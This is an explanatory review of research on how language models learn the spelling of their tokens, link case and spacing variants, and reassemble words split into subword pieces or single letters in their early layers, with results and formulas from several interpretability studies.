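Shared contexts can link forms of a word only if those forms appear often enough in the training data. This method is unreliable for a misspelling that occurs once, or for one of the hundreds of ways to split a long word into tokens. A model that has learned which letters its tokens contain has a more general solution, because it can recognize when an unfamiliar sequence of tokens spells a familiar word.

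Models learn a good deal about spelling, though somewhat less than the best-known figure suggests. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that Kaushal and Mahowald's score of 93.7 for reading letters from GPT-J's embeddings matches only the result for the letter "z". Across all letters, they measured a probe accuracy of 88.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe can also use token length as a clue, because longer tokens contain more letters. When they compared tokens of equal length, accuracy fell to 84.0%.

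To find out where this knowledge comes from, Kaushal and Mahowald trained small GPT models on altered text. With normal English text and a byte-pair tokenizer, the probe was right 66.7% of the time. With whole words as tokens, which reveal nothing about the letters inside them, accuracy was still 61.2%. It dropped to 50.0% when each word was given a random new spelling. With whole-word tokens, all of the models' knowledge of spelling must therefore have come from the way English spelling relates to meaning and grammar. For example, "slip", "slide" and "slope" have related meanings and all start with "sl". Endings are an even better clue. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognizes adverbs can guess a "y" and usually be right. Removing word endings from the training text lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.3%.

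Tokenizers also reveal information about letters in a less obvious way. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text at random, with a new replacement each time, so that no words or spelling rules remained. The probe did no better than chance when whole strings were tokens, but it scored 58.2% with a byte-pair tokenizer.

The reason is that the merge rules limit which tokens can be neighbours. If a tokenizer merges "t" and "h" early on, for instance, it might split "pothole" into "po", "th" and "ole", but it cannot produce "pot" and "hole". So within a word, tokens that end in "t" rarely come before tokens that begin with "h". A model that learns these patterns also learns something about the letters in its tokens. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a specially designed tokenizer. The probe scored 62.4% on the tokenizer's output and 50.1% after they replaced each token with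 a random one of the same length, which destroys the patterns.

English spelling also restricts where letters can appear. For example, "ck" rarely starts a word. To isolate the effect of these restrictions, Sato and Sasano split words into three-letter pieces, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe could not identify letters in the first pieces of words (50.1%), but it did well on later pieces (80.3%), where the preceding letters limit what can follow.

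Kaushal and Mahowald propose that inconsistent tokenization also teaches models how tokens are spelled. A model sees the same word as one token in some places and as several in others, and linking the two would help it predict text. It could memorize each link separately, but learning the spellings covers all of them, including splits it has never seen.

One test of this used simple word vectors trained on 1.1 billion characters of text. With GPT-J's usual splits, the probe scored 63.2. Giving each word a 5% chance of a random split raised the score to 66.0. At 10% it was 65.6, and at 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in so little text.

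The proposal is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a gain of under three points in a method without any layers. Sato and Sasano's results also show that some spelling knowledge arises without variants, since words have no variants in a text made of random letters. No one knows how much inconsistent tokenization contributes in a full-sized model. If it contributes a lot, a tokenizer that treats words more consistently would have a hidden drawback, because the model would get less practice at spelling.

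### Designs that build in the link

Designers can build the relation between "now" and "Now" into the embeddings or the tokenizer, so that the model doesn't have to discover it. UniCase, the model that adds a casing vector to the vector of the lower-case word, also predicts the base word and the casing separately, and casing errors count a tenth as much as base-word errors. Powalski and Stanisławek report that UniCase averaged 83.3 on GLUE for normal text, compared with 82.9 for the RoBERTa model they trained for comparison. Part of this small gain may come from UniCase's larger vocabulary, since its 32,000 base words cover about 90,000 cased forms. The gap was much larger on text in capitals, even though the fine-tuning examples were also in capitals, which gave RoBERTa a chance to adapt.

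Land and Meister's tokenizer gets a similar effect by using special tokens for word boundaries and capitals. Unlike the merges that Schäfer and colleagues tried, this loses no information, because the original text can always be rebuilt. They trained models with 298 million parameters and measured the bits needed per byte of text, where fewer is better. The full scheme lowered the figure from 0.885 to 0.879 in English and from 0.550 to 0.542 in Russian. Korean showed no gain, although its vocabulary had the largest share of entries that differ only by a space, so fewer duplicates can't be the whole explanation. The markers also show whether a piece begins or ends a word, and Land and Meister say they cannot separate the effect of this from that of removing duplicates.

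Other methods keep the vocabulary fixed but vary how words are split during training. Subword regularization chooses at random among several possible splits of a word each time it occurs. BPE-dropout does much the same by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges. The model is then trained on "schema" + "tics" as well as the usual split, which gives it practice in treating them alike. According to Schäfer and colleagues, such methods can improve language models, whereas their own randomly chosen duplicates made models worse. They suggest this may be because duplicates enlarge the vocabulary, while alternative splits reuse existing tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald's word-vector test, a small version of this kind of training, suggests that a little variation is useful and that a lot can be harmful when data is limited.

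Spelling bee embeddings, by Rabe and colleagues, give the model the letters directly. Each token keeps its own embedding, and the model averages it with a second vector that it builds from the token's first 16 bytes. (A byte is a unit of computer text, and an English letter takes up one.) The formula is

$$e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}\right)$$

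where $e_{b_i}$ is the vector for the byte at position $i$, $R_i$ is a rotation that encodes the position, and $\alpha$ scales the sum so that the two parts are about equally long. This requires only 256 additional vectors, one for each possible byte.

In models with up to about 800 million parameters, the change reduced the computing power needed to reach the same quality by about 8%. The advantage did not shrink when the researchers trained a small model on ten times more data. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could spell words backwards. The letters contain most of what the model needs from an embedding. When the researchers removed the tokens' own embeddings and kept only the bytes, the test loss was 2.915, almost the same as the 2.912 of a normal model. With both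 parts, it was 2.897.

Rabe and colleagues didn't test how their models handle altered text. Under their design, "now" and "Now" share two of their three bytes, but "now" and "NOW" share none because capital and small letters are different bytes. The model still has to learn that "N" and "n" are related, but it can learn this once per letter instead of once per word.

Byte-level models have no learned vocabulary and read text one byte at a time. In their input, "now" and "Now" always differ by a single byte, and adding a space leaves the other bytes unchanged. Rabe and colleagues write that such models can match or exceed token-based ones when both train on the same data, but need far more computation because the sequences are much longer. Newer designs reduce the computation by learning to group bytes inside the model. Byte-level models still need merging, and they have to assemble every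 word from its letters, including the common ones that other models receive whole.

Of these results, only those for UniCase directly measure how well a model handles altered text. The others show that linking variants can make training somewhat more efficient.

### How merging changes over the course of training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, used those of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, to follow the merging of alternative splits. They took programming problems, re-split about half of the tokens at random, and recorded the internal vector at the last token of the prompt. For layer $l$, with $h_l^{0}$ as the vector for the default split and $h_l^{\mu}$ as the vector for the $\mu$-th of $S$ random splits, they computed the average shift

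$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{S}\sum_{\mu=1}^{S}\left(h_l^{\mu} - h_l^{0}\right)\right\rVert$$

and also how widely the vectors for different splits scatter. Both fell considerably during training, though not to zero. Prompts with typos showed a similar pattern. The exception was the last layer, where the average shift grew.

This looks like gradual merging, though some of the trend may reflect the size of the vectors. The measure uses absolute distances, which also shrink if all of the model's vectors get shorter. The last layer in this analysis differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, yet the shift grew in one and fell in the other. Cosine similarity would avoid this problem.

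Jain and colleagues also tested how often the model solved the problems. Its failure rate fell early in pretraining and again when the developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The rate fell for default and random splits together, but stayed higher for random ones throughout. The researchers see this as a sign that later training plays a dominant role in making models robust to different splits. However, the model also became better at programming over the same period, which could explain much of the improvement. They note that robustness follows general ability and does not emerge as a separate skill.

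Models also gain some knowledge of spelling early in training and add to it slowly. In the small GPT model that Sato and Sasano trained, the probe's accuracy was 61.4% at the first of five checkpoints and 66.7% at the last.

No comparable study has been found for capitals and leading spaces. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) is the closest. It follows the embedding tables of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through more than 150 checkpoints each, but it compares them with human judgements of word similarity, with grammatical categories and with word frequency. The same checkpoints could be used to find when "now" and "Now" begin to converge, and whether the rarer form lags behind.

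## How early layers rebuild a word that was split

When a model receives "poor" as "po" and "or", neither embedding has much to do with poverty. "Po" could begin "poem" or "pocket", and "or" is itself a common word. The model has to combine the two tokens into a vector close to the one it would have for "poor" as a single token. Researchers call this detokenization, and most evidence suggests it happens in the first few layers.

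The model combines the tokens of a split word at the last one, because information in these models only flows forwards. At "po", the model has no access to the next token, which could be "or" or "em". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still turn out to be about a space station, so the model can only bring in facts about the tower once it reaches "Needle". There are exceptions, since a model that has received "The", "E" and "iff" may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

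### Neurons that respond to whole words

The term "detokenization" dates from 2022. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had found neurons (single units inside an MLP) that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Those researchers proposed that early layers turn the tokenizer's arbitrary pieces into representations of real words, which later layers use.

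In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to specific two-word compounds. They used 21 compounds whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they found neurons that responded to the pair but not to other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

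Several such neurons together are much more reliable than one. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations. Phrases can share neurons this way because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position, so two phrases never use the same neuron at the same place. A limited number of neurons can therefore recognize a far larger number of words and phrases. The model also needs this system when a missing space splits a common word, as in "Har|vard".

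### What disappears from the last token

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a token and its neighbours from the vector at that token's position. They tested the probes on Wikipedia text, including about 80,600 final tokens of multi-token words for Llama-2-7b. At these final tokens, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the final token and for the tokens before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers call this token erasure and think the model overwrites the pieces as it forms the word. The names of people and places showed the same pattern.

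They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

Each part of the score measures how much a probe's probability for the correct token drops between layers 1 and 9. For $d_{\text{last}}$, the probe identifies the last token at its own position. Other probes identify the two tokens just before each position in the sequence. $D_{\text{inside}}$ sums these probes' drops for tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ sums their drops for tokens before it. Dividing by $2n+1$, the number of drops, makes long and short sequences comparable. "Cal|g|ary" gets a high score if "Cal" and "g" become unreadable at "ary". Its score falls if the word before "Calgary" also becomes unreadable, because the real unit would then be longer.

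The score works poorly as a detector of words. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they made up fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists", perhaps because this model's vocabulary is four times as large and leaves fewer words to assemble. The erasure can't be complete, since Llama-2-7b can copy text token by token.

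### The inner lexicon

If early layers assemble words, the resulting vector should work as a substitute for the word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested this and concluded that models have an "inner lexicon", a stock of words much larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

One experiment tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. The researchers took 10,000 English words that the model's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words. Each token kept its usual position, so "ing" stayed at the end. A simple classifier then compared the model's vector at the last token with those of training examples, and labeled each item as a word or nonword based on the four most similar examples. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At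 the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, so the model seems to be responding to a complete word rather than just a familiar sequence.

In the next experiment, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the preceding 100 tokens as context, then compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table at each layer. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the closest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of words, it was the closest in at least one layer, though this measure is generous because a match in any of dozens of layers counts.

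A word without its own token has no row to compare with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They took the vector at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a word, and asked the model to repeat that word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. Across all layers, it produced 77.4% of the words at least once. The other 22.6% may be missing from the inner lexicon.

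The researchers also added the assembled vectors to the model's vocabulary as new entries, without changing its other weights. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. When they instead built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of the pieces, the figure was 47.3%. An assembled vector therefore contains much more of the information useful for prediction than the average of the pieces does.

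*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that in Patchscopes, familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted vector while the model writes its answer. This could make the results look worse if a common word displaces a rare one that the model had assembled correctly, or better if the model guesses the rest of a half-assembled word.

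Gong and colleagues identified split words from a model's internal vectors, without having it generate text. They split 500 single-token words in two ("air" + "port") and put each into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember a concept, followed by the statement that Paris is the capital of France. They took the vectors from the Paris sentence, subtracted what was common to all the words, and compared the remainder with a reference direction for each of the 500 words. The best match was the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B. The best result using only the pieces was 66.8%. The results show that newer models recover the identity of almost all such words, though picking one word out of 500 is easier than picking it out of a whole vocabulary. Because the vectors come from a later sentence, the method can't locate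 where the model assembled the word.

Models can also assemble a split word in stages. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the model often builds a word from the front. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the third token in the fifth layer. They observed the same pattern in several languages, from English to Gujarati. They conclude that the inner lexicon is compositional, with parts of words serving as steps toward whole words.

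### How attention finds the other pieces

To assemble a word, attention heads must bring information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Kaplan and colleagues measured how strongly the second token attended to the first in 5,571 two-token words. This attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. Compared with these second tokens, single-token words attended less to the preceding token in the early layers and more in the later ones.

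Kamoda and colleagues explained part of this without running a model at all. They analysed the weights of the first layer of GPT-2, which determine how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. In this layer, the attention score is a sum of six terms, some of which depend on the tokens and others on their positions. The term for how well two tokens go together is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

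where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_j$ is that of an earlier token, $W$ is a matrix from the head's weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ rescale the input vectors. With "iens" as the current token, they calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the head they number 7, the highest score went to " sap", which makes "sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", which makes "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top five included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

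The scores were then compared with how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text, using AUROC. This is roughly the chance that a real predecessor of a token scores higher than a token that never precedes it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly attends to other copies of the current token. Two of the position terms direct attention to nearby tokens, so a head like head 7 attends more to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word.

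This analysis covers only one layer of a small, old model. It also doesn't explain how a head would avoid combining a complete word with the word before it. A head that finds the right token may still move little useful information to the last position, and to check this, researchers have to intervene while the model is running.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter did this with pairs of words that share one token. They measured success by canonicity, the similarity in a late layer between the states for the split word and for the same word as one token. Llama-2-7B assembles one word in each pair well and the other badly, and their canonicity differs by at least 0.30. The model received only a start-of-text marker and the two tokens, so it couldn't guess the word from context.

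In 6,409 of the pairs, the words share their last token, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The vector at the second position starts as the embedding of "or" in both words. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't distinguish the two words until attention copies information from "po" or "err". The higher canonicity of "po|or" must therefore depend on that information.

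In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first token, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). The first position cannot receive information from the second, so the vector at "fo" is the same for both words in every layer, and attention can copy the same information from it. The difference must come from what the model does with "lder" or "od" at the second position, where the MLP does most of the processing.

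The second token also helps determine how much a head attends to the first, so attention could still deliver different information in the two cases. Busigin and Pinter found that the layer 1 attention outputs for the two words had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens.

They then used activation patching, replacing one component's output in the badly assembled word with its counterpart from the well-assembled one. They measured how far this moved the final state towards the *other* word, so that "err|or" would end up resembling "poor":

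$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the well-assembled word's single-token state. Replacing the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (the model's second layer) for pairs like "po|or" and "err|or" raised the average $c$ from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits reach 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap. No other single component in any layer had as large an effect. The largest effect of any MLP was 28%, in layer 2.

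For pairs like "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same replacement of the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first copies information about the first token to the second position, and the MLP then combines it with the second token. Both replacements also changed the model's predictions for the next word, so they affect more than the similarity score.

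Attention to the preceding token is useful for many things besides assembling words, so Busigin and Pinter also applied the attention replacement to pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", as a control. The replacement closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases and 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

A few heads do most of the copying. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three closed 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Almost all of the effect came from what the heads copied from the first position rather than how strongly they attended to it.

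The output of these heads is only weakly similar to the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a small nudge in the right direction, which the MLP then uses. Setting the output of the layer 1 MLP to zero at the second position lowered the canonicity of well-assembled words from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP had a similar effect, but removing any single MLP beyond layer 3 made little difference.

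### Does the MLP look words up or compose them?

Researchers disagree about what the MLPs do when early layers rebuild a split word. In Kaplan and colleagues' account, attention gathers the pieces, and the MLPs then retrieve the word from a lexicon stored in their weights. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word by a continuous transformation of its input.

Kaplan and colleagues' main evidence comes from words like "eating", which they split into "eat" and "ing". They removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the last token fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This test is partly circular, since they removed the vectors that resembled the word and then measured resemblance to the word.

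A second test avoids the circularity. The model had to name the capitals of countries, and its accuracy was 95% when the country names were intact and 88% when they were split. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. So the model needs these outputs to answer the question. But an MLP that composes the word would also produce a vector that resembles it, so the test doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

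Busigin and Pinter tested for lookup by multiplying the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. The canonicity of well-assembled words increased smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, then declined above 1. They argue that the lack of a threshold or sudden step rules out discrete retrieval.

This conclusion seems too strong. If $h$ is the rest of the residual stream and $m$ is the MLP's output, the test replaces $h + m$ with $h + \alpha m$. The similarity of $h + \alpha m$ to any fixed vector changes smoothly with $\alpha$ even if the MLP has looked up $m$ in a table, because the scaling happens after the lookup. The test does show that the later layers don't "snap" to a word once the signal is strong enough. Testing for a threshold inside the MLP would require scaling its input, such as the signal from the attention heads.

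Some words seem to need memorizing. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from the tokens "pat" and "rolling". A model has to learn what that combination means and store it somewhere in its weights. The parts of a word such as "prepared", by contrast, contribute to its meaning in a regular way.

In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared words with meaningful parts to words without them, such as "limit" split into "li" and "mit". They ran the two pieces of each word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then used 2,745 words to find the rotation that best maps these sums onto the vectors for whole words, and tested it on 687 others. In all six models they studied, the rotated sums matched the whole-word vectors better for words with meaningful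 parts.

The models differed in how well simple addition worked. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well in most layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good at first but got worse in later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was poor after the embedding layer. But when the Llama models processed both pieces together, which let attention combine them, the sums matched well in the middle layers. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorization. Addition can't be the whole mechanism in any model because it ignores the order of the pieces. Gong and colleagues note that it would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

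The "lookup" and "composition" accounts are closer than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that a model can store the same word in more than one layer. Gurnee and colleagues' shared neurons could plausibly do this. Each neuron would contribute to many words, and a particular combination of neurons would produce each word. The model would then store knowledge of words, as in a lexicon, without having a separate entry for each one.

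### Words of three or more tokens

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments with words split into up to six tokens. To see how many layers it takes to assemble a word, they replaced the whole vector at the last token, one layer at a time. If the replacement at a given layer closes most of the gap, the information from the earlier tokens has already reached the last token by that layer. The replacement closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, and by layer 5 for three-token words that differed in the first token. Even for six-token words, it took only until layer 6.

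This is possible because the middle tokens pass information along. For example, "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in their first token. The vector for "ic" soon contains information about whether "ant" or "part" came before it. To measure how much the last token depends on this information, Busigin and Pinter took words that the model assembles well and replaced the vectors at the middle positions with those from a partner word that it assembles badly. The middle tokens stayed the same, so any damage had to come from losing the information about the first token.

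Replacing a middle position did most of its damage in two or three layers, and these layers were about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the five-token words, this was about 1.6 times the sum of the damage from replacing each position separately, so the other positions partly compensate when only one is replaced. Such relays could also explain why Mehta and colleagues could read "Lay" in the middle of "Layla", although the two studies used different models.

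Changing a word's capitalization can change the number of tokens it is split into, and therefore the depth at which the model assembles it. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. If these words follow the same pattern as the artificial splits, the model would need about three more layers to assemble the lower-case form.

### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. The table gives the first layer at which replacing the vector at the last token closes at least 80% of the gap.

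| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
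| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The models differ in how they represent the order of tokens. Models with learned absolute positions add a trained vector for each token's position to its embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the result depends on the distance between two tokens. Busigin and Pinter report that models assemble two-token words at a depth of 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and its results are in between.

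Their explanation is that an attention head that works with distances can easily find the previous token. A model with absolute positions would first have to compute from two separate vectors that the positions are adjacent, which could take several layers. They have not tested this. The closest comparison in the table is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share a tokenizer, a training set and a type of MLP. GPT-J reaches the 80% mark at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. The two also differ in size, but size doesn't seem to matter much, since Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B have identical results.

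Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 has weights well suited to finding the other half of a split word. But in two larger versions, GPT-2 Large and XL, replacing the whole vector at the last token after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. If the smallest model works the same way, its first layer may find the right token without passing on much of the information needed to rebuild the word.

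### Detecting a failed assembly

If the early layers determine whether a word comes together, their vectors should show whether it worked. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and calculated the average vector of each group at the last token in an early layer. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

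$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The probe scores a new word by how far its vector extends in this direction. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. A new probe fitted on split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. A probe fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences, so it doesn't depend on having seen a particular word. With shuffled labels, the result was no better than chance.

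Across the twelve models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures overstate how well the probe would do on all words, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify. Busigin and Pinter suggest that such a probe could flag failures before a model finishes its answer.

All of their experiments, including those behind the probe, use only words with a single-token form, as canonicity requires. The researchers also lowercased their English word lists, so the results don't cover capitals. It is still unknown whether the same two stages assemble names, technical terms and other words that the tokenizer always splits. Such words could be easier for a model, because "L|ay|la" appears in training every time the name occurs in that form, while the default tokenizer never splits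 " poor" into "po" and "or". They could also be harder, because they tend to be rare. Kaplan and colleagues' results for them were mixed, and more than a fifth of the words weren't readable in any layer.

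## How models recover words from single letters and misspellings

When researchers split "poor" into "po" and "or", the pieces still narrow down the word a lot. A model that receives "p", "o", "o" and "r" has to combine many more pieces to recover it. The misspelling "poro" poses a different problem because, although it has all the right letters, even a model that combined its pieces perfectly would produce a string that isn't an English word.

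Yang and colleagues tested letter-by-letter input on the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both on science), CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. Without extra training, each model answered the questions once with the text split into the default tokens and once with one token per character.

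### Finding words in the letters

Yang and colleagues use the term "word recovery" for the reappearance of a word's usual token inside the model. To detect it, they compared the internal vector $h$ at each letter with every row of the input embedding table:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{embed}}\, h)$$

The result $p$ gives each token in the vocabulary a share of the total, with the largest shares for the tokens that fit $h$ best. Researchers more often use the output embeddings, which show what the model is about to predict, but the input embeddings suit this question better. If the vector at the "s" of "g", "a", "s" fits the input embedding for "gas", the model has built something like the vector it would have received if "gas" had been a single token in the input.

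The table shows each model's highest recovery score in any layer and how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it received the questions letter by letter. The recovery score is the percentage of a text's default tokens that appear among the five best fits at any letter.

| Question set | Gemma-2-9B: loss | Recovery | Qwen2.5-7B: loss | Recovery | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
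| ARC-Easy | 3.5 | 96.8 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 35.8 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.0 | 96.6 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 33.8 | 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.9 | 96.4 | 9.1 | 51.1 | 33.4 | 55.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 7.8 | 95.7 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 30.8 | 58.6 |

All three models recover more than half of the tokens, but at different depths. Gemma recovers most of them in the early layers, and its score stays high after that. Llama recovers about a quarter early and most of the rest in a sharp rise in the middle and later layers. For each model, the curves look much the same on all four question sets. They also keep their shape when the test counts only the single best fit or as many as twenty, and when words are split at random into larger pieces.

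Long tokens are harder to recover, especially for Qwen. For two-character tokens, the three models have similar peak scores, from 0.83 to 0.89. For tokens with five or more characters, Gemma reaches 0.82 and Llama 0.72, but Qwen reaches only 0.39.

### Removing the recovered words

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the recovered words by removing each word's direction from the vectors at its letters, from a chosen layer through to the last. In all three models, accuracy dropped a lot when the removal started in the early layers where words first become recoverable. The later the removal started, the less accuracy dropped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use the words early on, and that by the later layers the information has already moved to where it is needed.

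This is probably right, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, a removal that starts earlier also edits more layers, so some of the extra damage may come from the amount of editing rather than its timing. Second, Qwen2.5-7B has separate tables for input and output embeddings. The researchers measured recovery with the input table but removed directions taken from the output table, so they did not remove quite what they had measured. Gemma uses one table for both, so its results are easier to interpret.

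### Blocking attention between the letters of a word

The letters of a word can only be combined if attention heads copy information between their positions. Yang and colleagues blocked this by changing the attention scores between letters $j$ and $k$ of the same word:

$$A_{jk} \leftarrow -\infty$$

A score of minus infinity becomes an attention weight of zero. The letters and other words could still attend to each other. Taken literally, the formula also stops a letter from attending to itself, which might itself do some damage.

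Blocking from the early layers onward greatly reduced accuracy, but starting in later layers had much less effect. Blocking only in the first five layers lowered recovery scores for every model and question set, so the models don't fully make up for the loss in later layers, where attention works normally.

One example suggests that the block impairs the model's recovery of specific words and leaves the rest of the model working. The researchers spelled out a question about the capital of France and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". Without the block, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. With it, "Paris" fell to 18%, followed by "Rome" (17%), "Berlin" (12%) and "Madrid" (7%). The model still answered with capital cities, but it had mostly lost the information about which country was meant. "Paris" may have stayed in first place because some information about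 "France" got through, or just because it is a common answer to such questions.

### Why the recovery score doesn't rank models

When given single letters, Llama loses between three and sixteen times as much accuracy as Qwen, depending on the question set, although recovery alone would suggest that Llama should cope better. The mismatch between recovery and accuracy is even clearer in Mistral-7B, which the researchers added later. Its recovery curve is broadly similar to that of Qwen2.5-7B, but it loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy, compared with Qwen's 2.3. Its accuracy falls to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

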